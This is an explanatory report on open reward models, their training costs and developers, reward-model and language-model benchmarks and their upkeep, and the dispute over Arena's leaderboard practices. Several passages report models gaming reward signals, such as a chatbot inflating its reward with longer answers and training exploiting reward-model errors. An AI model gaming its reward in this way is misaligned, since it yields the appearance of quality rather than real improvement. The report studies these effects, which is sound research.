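Adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels brought almost no improvement. Merging the popular public datasets did not help either. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9, below the 69.4 from a single Allen Institute dataset. But a model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, beat INF-ORM. Scores kept rising as the researchers added curated pairs, so more data did help once the labels were good.

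Human annotation improved the reward model more when annotators had more help. In a test of the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the notes written by language models, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. This is stronger evidence for careful checking with good tools than for human judgement alone.

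The selection of training pairs is also a reason to discount the benchmark gains. Annotators prioritized pairs with objective, uncontroversial answers and discarded those they couldn't decide. Most of the benchmarks also use questions with a clear right answer, so they favor a model trained on such pairs. Liu and colleagues concede that their rules may miss minority preferences, and the scores are weak evidence of how well a model judges questions on which reasonable people differ.

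### What a training run costs

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 26 million pairs, and each pair has two answers of 1,000 tokens. The model reads 52 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the score and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

6 × 8 billion × 52 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

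An NVIDIA H100, a common chip for AI training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would take about 1,700 hours to complete the run, which would cost about $5,200 at $3 an hour. Skywork used 64 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At the same speed, they could finish in little more than a day. Training on 290,000 pairs would take one H100 about 19 hours and cost less than $60. Prompts add to these times and costs, especially in long conversations.

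The final training run is a small part of the budget. Skywork had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 in total. Liu and colleagues estimate that each label cost $0.10 to $0.70, far below the $10 a pair estimated earlier for three careful judgements. Some judgements took only ten seconds, and Liu and colleagues did part of the work without extra pay. For planning, they suggest $0.05 for a pair labelled by language models with human guidance and $0.01 for one curated automatically. The estimates below apply those prices to all of SynPref-40M.

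| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 26 million pairs, one pass | $5,200 |
| Failed or discarded runs | Nine more of the same size | $47,000 |
| Human labels | 78,000 to 117,000 at $0.10 to $0.70 | $8,000 to $82,000 |
| Guided labels from language models | One million at $0.05 | $50,000 |
| Automatic curation | 39 million pairs at $0.01 | $390,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, scalar reward model | 100,000 prompts, eight answers each | $210 |
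| Reinforcement learning, generative reward model | The same, comparing every pair of answers once | $560 |

Curation costs 85 to 100 times as much as the final run, excluding researchers' salaries. The bottleneck is therefore reliable labels, which take months of work to get, rather than computing power. A smaller project would spend less on curation, but more than Liu and colleagues' sample budget of $50,000 implies. In one version, 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided ones leave no money for the several million automatically curated pairs in the same plan.

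Reinforcement learning appears to need little computing time here because the model being trained also has 8 billion parameters. Computing time rises with the size of the model and the number of attempts. The estimate assumes answers of 1,000 tokens, judgements of 500 tokens, and chips that run at 10% of peak speed when generating text and 40% otherwise. The generative reward model takes about 14 times as much computing time as the scalar one to judge the answers.

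By these calculations, a university group with a well-curated dataset can fit a reward model to its own base model for a few thousand dollars or less. New projects still rely heavily on older datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drew mainly on UltraFeedback and Skywork's 2024 set of 80,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues used the same Skywork set, along with HelpSteer3 and two smaller datasets.

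### Who releases open reward models

Companies release most of the leading models. Universities and nonprofits contribute too, usually alongside a research paper.

| Developer | Kind | Recent open reward models | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Company | Nemotron GenRM series, 2025 to 2026 | Mostly generative |
| Skywork | Company | Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | Scalar |
| Alibaba | Company | WorldPM-72B, 2025 | Scalar |
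| Contextual AI | Company | LMUnit, 2025 | Generative, with rubrics |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | Seven models released with RewardBench 2, 2025 | Scalar |
| University of Illinois | University | RM-R1, 2025 | Generative |

Of these six developers, only NVIDIA seems to update its reward models regularly. NVIDIA trained its 2024 scalar model only on HelpSteer2, according to its post *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*. By May 2025, NVIDIA had a 49-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning and then a whole-number score, according to Featherless AI's *Llama 3 3 Nemotron Super 49B GenRM* (2025). More generative models followed in October and December 2025 and in March 2026.

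The latest reward model came out in June 2026 with Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter language model. NVIDIA used it in Ultra's preference training and published it with the training recipes. According to the model card hosted by FriendliAI (2026), it scores two answers for helpfulness, ranks them, and can apply principles that users supply. The licence allows commercial use. But at 16 bits per parameter the weights take up about 1.1 terabytes, so running it requires at least fourteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Skywork's models fit on one.

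Many users stay with much older models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded Hugging Face downloads of five well-known reward models from 2024 over the 30 days to 27 July 2026. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had 77,305 downloads and ArmoRM had 42,101, while the other three had fewer than 700 each. These figures don't count users, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, but they suggest that use is concentrated on a few models, whether or not their developers still update them.

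This concentration matters because models with common origins can share faults. Three of the five models come from Llama, and INF-ORM's training data derives from Skywork's. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether the models scored sentences that expressed stereotypes higher than sentences that contradicted them. On gender, four of the five scored the stereotype higher 63% to 67% of the time, and the fifth showed no clear tendency either way. A wider group of models with more varied origins showed a similar pattern, so shared data can't fully explain it. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to show less stereotyping on race and religion, but not on gender.

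### Whether demand has fallen

Checkable rewards have reduced the need for reward models in mathematics and coding, but much less so in open-ended conversation, which *RRC* (2026) studies using reward models trained on HelpSteer3. *Open Rubric System* (February 2026) still describes scalar reward models as the basis of most reinforcement learning for general-purpose language models. NVIDIA also continues to train a new reward model for each large Nemotron release, which suggests that checkable rewards are not enough.

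Direct preference optimization also competes with reward models. *RewardEval*, the version of Malik and colleagues' paper submitted for review, mentions reports that simpler methods like this one often work better. These reports contradict the comparisons that Lambert cites.

General judge models are a stronger competitor. Liu and colleagues combined the votes of all the language models they had used for labelling and averaged 86.0% on their seven benchmarks, about the same as their main 8-billion-parameter reward model. Running that many large models on every answer would be impractical in most training runs. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less compute. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt in advance, and a smaller model wrote short programs to check requirements such as length. Qwen3.5-35B,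 a general-purpose model with no special training as a judge, then graded the answers.

This system scored 85.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for Skywork's main model and 86.5% for Skywork's experimental version. On RM-Bench it scored 91.1%, below the main model's 92.8%. Training with it raised Qwen3 4B's average on five tests of writing and instruction following from 51.4 to 60.1. The system needed no human preference labels, but it makes a separate judgement for every item in the rubric. With ten items and an overall grade, it makes eleven judgements per answer, while a scalar reward model scores each answer in one pass.

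General-purpose models used as judges also improve without any work by reward-model developers. In Weng and colleagues' tests without rubrics or checking programs, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 66.3% on RewardBench 2, and the newer Qwen3.5-35B scored 80.0%. A trained reward model does not improve after release until someone trains a successor, and in May 2026 the strongest one Weng and colleagues compared against was still Skywork's 2025 model.

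## How open evaluation suites are built and maintained

A research team can write an evaluation suite's questions, reference answers and scoring code once, for a paper. As long as the suite is in use, it also needs computing time to test new models and people to handle bug reports and repairs.

RewardBench 2, the Allen Institute's current test for reward models, cost far more to develop than it does to run. Malik and colleagues used 55,000 hours of computing on H100 chips for the whole project, or about $165,000 at $3 an hour. Much of that went to training about 125 reward models and using some of them in reinforcement learning, to check whether the test's scores predicted anything useful. Running the finished test on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes and costs roughly 40 cents. The researchers tested more than 160 models for about $90. Once built, a test like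 this takes mainly people's time to maintain.

### The first RewardBench

The Allen Institute released the original RewardBench in 2024, when reward models had no public test of their own. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model earns a point each time it scores the better answer higher.

Most of the material came from existing tests. The chat questions came from the chatbot tests AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and many of the harder ones came from LLMBar, a test designed to fool judge models. Each coding question paired a working program with a buggy one. In some safety pairs the right response was to refuse a dangerous request, and in others it was to answer a harmless question that only sounded dangerous.

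The overall score also depended on how the sections were weighted. The original formula included a fifth section, made of test questions from older preference datasets, at half weight. ArmoRM, the leader in 2024, scored 89.0% by that formula but averaged 90.8% over the four main sections.

By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95%, which left little room for improvement. Researchers call a test saturated when this happens. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold at many models exceeding 90%, because the test then no longer distinguishes the strongest ones.

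The test also risked contamination, because it reused public prompts that could easily end up in training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured how much contamination can affect results, using small language models and a mathematics test. Including a single copy of the mathematics test in the pretraining data gave a model a lower error than the researchers' scaling curves predicted for training on clean data with unlimited computing. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the much larger models people use.

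*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE tests, found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the old and new tests were closely correlated among reward models they had trained themselves, but less so among other developers' models. This may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old test.

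### RewardBench 2

For the new test, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no developer had seen. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people typed into a chatbot and agreed to share through the WildChat project. They compared all the prompts with twenty widely used tests and found no overlap. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them, rather than the 50% it would score with only two answers.

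| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | A majority vote among models' answers, then people |
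| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should not fulfil | GPT-4o with rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | People checked the method, not every answer |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | People |

The last domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red over green. Such a preference could cause reinforcement learning to teach a model to name the same colour every time. The reward model gets extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

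The final score is a plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain contains, so one prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one from Focus. In the safety domain, the right answer is always a refusal, so a reward model that simply favoured refusals would score well there. The first RewardBench guarded against this with 250 pairs in which the right answer was to help.

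Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one, partly because the format is harder. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 92% of the time will rank it above all three wrong answers only 78% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in Malik and colleagues' tests, but 90.1% when Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, turned the questions back into pairs. The lower scores leave more room to measure improvement, but they don't mean that reward models are much worse than people had thought.

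### Scores, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. In the first experiment, an instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

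Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The researchers trained the same version of Tülu 3 8B with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the runs.

| Starting model for the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
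| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, one of the deliberately poor models | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Training with a very bad reward model ruined the resulting model, so the test can identify reward models to avoid. Above that level, an 18-point difference in score made almost no difference to the outcome. The highest-scoring reward model was the best at picking answers, yet reinforcement learning with it brought almost no improvement. It was built from Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 8B, so a reward model can be mismatched with the model being trained even when the two are closely related. But Skywork's Llama-based reward model improved a Qwen model, so using different base models does not always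 cause a mismatch. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

A reward model that scores well on a test can still give a poor training signal. The test uses a fixed set of answers that other models wrote, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and exploits any errors in their scores. A flaw that lowers the test score by one point can therefore dominate a long training run. Accuracy tests also don't measure the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model that always puts the right answer first by a tiny margin gets full marks but gives the model in training little to learn from.

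NVIDIA's researchers compared reward models of different sizes for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). RewardBench scores broadly matched the quality of the reward models, but a higher-scoring one did not always produce a better chatbot. A chatbot trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths stayed much more stable.

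Generative reward models produce written reasoning, which can reveal when they make the correct choice for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who says a presentation went terribly. The reward model may correctly prefer a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. This choice would count as correct in an accuracy test, but a model trained on such choices may learn to use bullet points instead of sympathy.

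The researchers compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had nearly equal scores on three tests, including 88.5% and 87.9% on the paired version of RewardBench 2. They used each judge to train Qwen3 8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3 8B's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B as judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

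The better judge also came from the same model family as the model being trained, which may explain part of the result. Gemini 3 Pro generated the reference reasons and graded the judges against them, and it also scored best by far on the measure, with only 1.7% unsound. The ranking of judges by this measure is therefore less reliable than the finding that equally accurate judges can lead to opposite training results.

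### The case against open test data

The sharpest criticism of open tests came in Zhilin Wang's July 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang is the lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers and so a competitor of Skywork, whose new reward models prompted the post. Skywork's experimental 8-billion-parameter model had beaten all earlier open reward models on every test it was given. By Wang's own measurement, it even beat OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench, although it processes each answer only once while o3-mini generates thousands of words of reasoning.

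Wang thought this was implausibly good but could not check it, because Skywork had not released its training data. He also had in mind that Skywork's 2024 dataset had overlapped with RewardBench, where a Skywork model had ranked first. In a later clean-up, Skywork looked for runs of words shared with the test, but this method misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

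Wang then devised an indirect test. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions include an instruction for the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction has nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. Wang deleted it and the repeated letters in the answers, then scored the reward models again.

| Skywork reward model | Original questions | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
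|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with flipped pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| 2024 model, first version | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| 2024 model, second version | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The experimental model lost about 21 questions, while the others lost seven to nine. The main V2 model, which most people use, lost the fewest. The experimental model's larger drop suggests that it had learned something about the format of JudgeBench, though Wang cautioned that this did not prove contamination. With so few questions, chance may account for some of the difference.

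Wang argued more broadly that careful developers lose, and may give up, if rankings treat those who publish their data the same as those who publish only weights. Publishing data exposes developers to checks, while those who publish only weights can train on test questions with little risk. He compared this to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which sellers of good cars leave because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. He proposed labeling each model in the rankings by how open it is and keeping the questions in some tests private. He also suggested that someone could train a standard model with each reward model and compare the results.

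Later evidence supports part of his case. Liu and colleagues reported that Skywork's new reward models improve chatbots in reinforcement learning, which answers Wang's complaint that nobody had tested this. Skywork's main model also ranks first in the 2026 version of Malik and colleagues' paper on RewardBench 2, a test released only a month before the model. But it beats INF-ORM by only 7.6 points there, compared with 17.4 on RM-Bench and 19.0 on PPE Correctness, which had both been public since 2024. This pattern is consistent with the model being better than its predecessors, but by less than the older tests suggest. It could also arise because the tests measure different skills.

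Open tests are still in use, so the title's claim that they are dead goes too far. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) relied on RewardBench 2, RewardBench and RM-Bench. A Stanford database has results for 188 models on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 and lists it as not saturated. An open test is also safe for any model finished before the questions came out. After that, the test loses value as it ages. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that an old test's useful information increasingly comes from its few hard, unexposed questions, so the average score becomes a poor guide.

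Private questions would make cheating harder, but outsiders could not inspect them for mistakes. Wang could run his own check only because JudgeBench is public, and people found the formatting flaw in RewardBench's mathematics questions because anyone could read them. With a private test, everyone must trust the operator's questions, scoring and dealings with developers. LiveBench, a test for language models, compromises by adding new questions every month, but that requires a permanent staff.

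A standard training test would be harder to cheat, but it would be expensive. Each reinforcement-learning run by Malik and colleagues took 768 chip-hours, which costs about $2,300. One run for each of the 188 models in the Stanford database would cost about $430,000.

### Who keeps the general tools running

Researchers who test language models, as opposed to reward models, mostly use a few shared tools. These tools load a model, give it questions in a fixed format and score the responses.

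| Tool | Who maintains it in 2026 | Who pays | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI and outside contributors | EleutherAI's donors and some contributors' employers | Early lead developers changed jobs or affiliations |
| HELM | Volunteers | Previously Stanford University and corporate sponsors | Active development ended on 1 June 2026 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Nobody | Previously Hugging Face | Hugging Face retired it in March 2025 |
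| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | Mainly the British government | Development continues |

Maintaining an open evaluation suite such as EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness involves correcting how the program runs individual tests. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list more than a dozen such corrections in the May 2026 release alone. The program had corrupted some mathematical answers in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by deleting text in brackets. It had also left out the body of the question in RACE, a reading test. In MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it had put the answers to worked examples in the wrong part of the conversation. Sutawika and colleagues had already fixed a different fault in MMLU-Pro two releases earlier. Two groups using different versions of the program can therefore get different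 scores for the same model.

Much of this work comes from outsiders. The May release had more than 20 first-time contributors, and one volunteer, under the user name Chessing234, fixed many of the faulty tests. Contributors from companies such as AMD and IBM also work on the program, which helps keep it compatible with their products. Very few people review these changes and publish each version. The notes for EleutherAI's version 0.4.8 named a team of two, Baber Abbasi and Lintang Sutawika. Version 0.4.2 had listed both Sutawika and Hailey Schoelkopf under EleutherAI, but by 2026 Sutawika was at Carnegie Mellon University and Schoelkopf listed no affiliation. Releases continued, and Abbasi prepared the latest one, but the project would be vulnerable if Abbasi left too.

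A larger institution, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), built HELM to test models on qualities such as bias and efficiency as well as accuracy, as CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes. Its public rankings include the models' full responses so others can check them. Stanford added new rankings until late in the project's life, sometimes with outside partners. The luxury-goods group LVMH collaborated on one for long documents, and a Stanford programme for corporate affiliates paid for it. *HELM Arabic* followed in December 2025.

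Active development of HELM ended on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers make what repairs they can, but they add no features and test no new models for the rankings. On 3 June, for example, they corrected a bug in the first version of the Arabic ranking. The code and old results remain available, but parts of the program will probably stop working as AI companies withdraw models or change how other software connects to them.

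The Open LLM Leaderboard closed even though it was popular. Hugging Face supplied the staff and computing time, ran EleutherAI's evaluation program on models that users submitted, and published the ranking. Its team tested about 11,000 models in two years, according to Clémentine Fourrier, who leads the company's evaluation work. For the second version, in 2024, the company used 300 H100 GPUs to retest the main open models on harder questions.

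In February 2025 the team had to rescore 3,751 submissions because the scoring program had rejected correct math answers written in an unexpected format. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. A month later, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and pointed readers to rankings that other groups maintain.

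Hugging Face's evaluation team moved on to lighteval, its own testing program, and to a guidebook for people who build tests. The company also introduced Community Evals, which Dominguez describes in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* as a feature that lets each test host its own ranking and collect results from models' pages. This saves Hugging Face the cost of running every model, but it gives up the leaderboard's main advantage, which was that one team ran every model in the same way.

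Inspect is the only one of the four backed by a government. The UK AI Security Institute, a state research body that tests advanced models, released it in 2024 under a licence that allows almost any use. It can test agents that use tools and run code in an isolated environment, as well as models that answer questions. Outside researchers contribute ready-made tests to a companion collection, Inspect Evals. The institute needs the software for its own work, so it has a reason to keep fixing faults, which a university group loses once its paper is out. The institute would lose that reason too if the government changed its task or cut its budget.

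## How Arena went from a university project to a company paid by AI developers

Arena publishes a ranking of AI models and earns its money from the developers whose models it ranks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They turned it into a company, initially called LMArena, in 2025, and by October 2026 investors had valued it at $3.1 billion.

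### From votes to scores

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and judge two anonymous answers to each. Visitors who can't pick a winner may call a tie or reject both answers.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, because a simple win rate would penalise models that happened to face strong opponents. This also lets it compare two models that have never been paired, as long as they share some opponents. Arena reports the results on a scale borrowed from chess. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the lower-ranked model, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

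Arena tries to remove biases from its raw votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its scoring formula so that these advantages don't affect a model's score. It also discards votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

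Arena gives its visitors free use of leading commercial models, and early access to some unreleased ones, instead of paying them. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group behind the project, reports that the site collected about 53,000 votes in its first three months. By June 2026 it had collected 82 million votes and hosted 700 million conversations, according to the analyst firm Sacra. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, which suggests that many people come mainly to use the models. PRISM paid about 58 pence for each message whose answers a participant rated. At that rate, 82 million votes would cost about £48 million.

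Unpaid votes are less controlled than paid ones. Arena's visitors follow no common guidelines, and nobody makes them check an answer's facts before they vote. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that visitors are disproportionately software developers. An early release of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

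### Investors and revenue

The company has raised $450 million in three rounds.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No commercial product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million |
| June 2026 | None | No new valuation | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

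The first valuation is an estimate based on the company's statement that its value had nearly tripled by January. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the January round, according to LMArena's announcement (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

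All the revenue figures are extrapolations that take sales over a short period and project them over a year, so $100 million corresponds to about $8.3 million a month. Arena announced that figure in June, less than ten months after it launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. Customers pay by usage, and Sacra explains that the bill rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, contests, votes and prompts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena's chief executive acknowledged the income is not recurring. A customer that releases fewer models, or tests them elsewhere, can cut its spending without cancelling a subscription.

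In October Arena again reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million, so it is unclear how much sales grew over the summer. The company was valued at about 57 times annualised revenue in January and at most 31 times in October, and investors at both valuations were counting on considerable further growth.

### What developers buy

Customers of AI Evaluations get a detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors judged their models, broken down by fields such as law, medicine and software. They also get samples of the underlying votes and conversations so they can check the results, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In January the company named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Businesses choosing between models for their own use can also buy the service.

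Developers also use the public site to test models before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit". LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests and just over 400 public models. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models, so a test can provide training material as well as a score.

Arena's business resembles credit rating, in which bond issuers pay the agencies that grade them. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, in a statement that the Chinese technology site IT之家 quoted in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It has a commercial reason to stay credible, because developers would pay little for results that nobody trusted. But it could favour a customer without changing any votes, because it decides how often each model appears, how many unreleased versions a developer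 may test, when to retire a model and which votes to filter out.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues examined those decisions in April 2025, five months before Arena had anything to sell. They argue that large developers were already getting better treatment, but they don't allege that anyone paid for a better score. Visitors want to use the best-known models, so Arena already had reason to accommodate the companies that make them.

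The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a model company that competes in the ranking, and others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only one score. The researchers counted these versions by collecting about 5,800 contests from the site and asking the anonymous models who had made them. Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the ranking for models that read images. Google had ten on the main ranking, and no university group had any. The counts are approximate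 because models sometimes misidentify themselves. They also cover a three-month window that happened to include Meta's launch.

Developers also had unequal access to data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it. Developers receive more prompts when they have more versions in Arena and when their models appear more often. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, about ten times the highest rate for any Allen Institute model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open models received 8.9%.

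To test how useful this data is, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
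| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate but did not improve its general knowledge. This may be partly because visitors repeat prompts, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### How much private testing helps

Private testing inflates scores because every score contains some luck. If a developer tests several versions and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be higher than the same version would get from new voters. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 50 points for the best of 20 versions in the text of their paper, but about 100 points for the best of ten in a summary.

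Arena published a point-by-point reply. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores. Arena ran its own simulation with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes for each, and the highest-scoring one gained only about 11 points.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the effect of luck alone. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5 / √3000, or about 0.9 percentage points. That is worth about 6.3 points on Arena's scale. The highest of 50 such scores lies, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean:

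2.25 × 6.3 ≈ 14 points

A 14-point advantage amounts to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. It also shrinks as new votes come in after release.

According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues replied that the versions developers really submit differ in ability, unlike 50 identical models. If the versions' true scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the highest-scoring of 20 would score about 48 points above the average, close to the figure in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. About 45 of those points would reflect a real difference in what visitors prefer.

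Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if "best" means best liked by Arena's visitors, but it is unfair that some developers get more attempts than others. A developer with 27 versions can find the one these voters prefer, while a developer with one version has to guess, and can rank lower even if its models are better on average. Private testing therefore seems to distort the ranking more by giving developers unequal help in pleasing voters than by producing false scores.

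Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the live site. In the first, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. The gap is therefore not evidence of a real difference, but it shows that luck alone can move a model several places. In the second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

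### Where the two sides agree and differ

The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open models. Adding the open-weight models in Singh and colleagues' estimates brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

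Arena also rejected the training experiment, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test judged by a language model. The experiment can't measure how many places a model would gain on the live ranking. But Arena-Hard's results had closely matched the live ranking across existing models, so the experiment is still fair evidence that Arena's data helps with the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write.

The two sides disagree most directly about access. Arena said it had published its rules for private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that few developers knew they could privately test multiple versions. Both accounts may be true, since testing that is open to every developer still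 favours companies with many versions to test.

Retiring older models can also distort the ranking, though this has had less attention. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D left before the second kind became common, the order of all four models changed. On the real site, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena says it reweights votes so that unequal appearances don't bias the scores, but reweighting can't supply votes on new kinds of prompt that a retired model never answered.

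### What Arena changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena gives results for unreleased versions only to the developer, who may withdraw a version |
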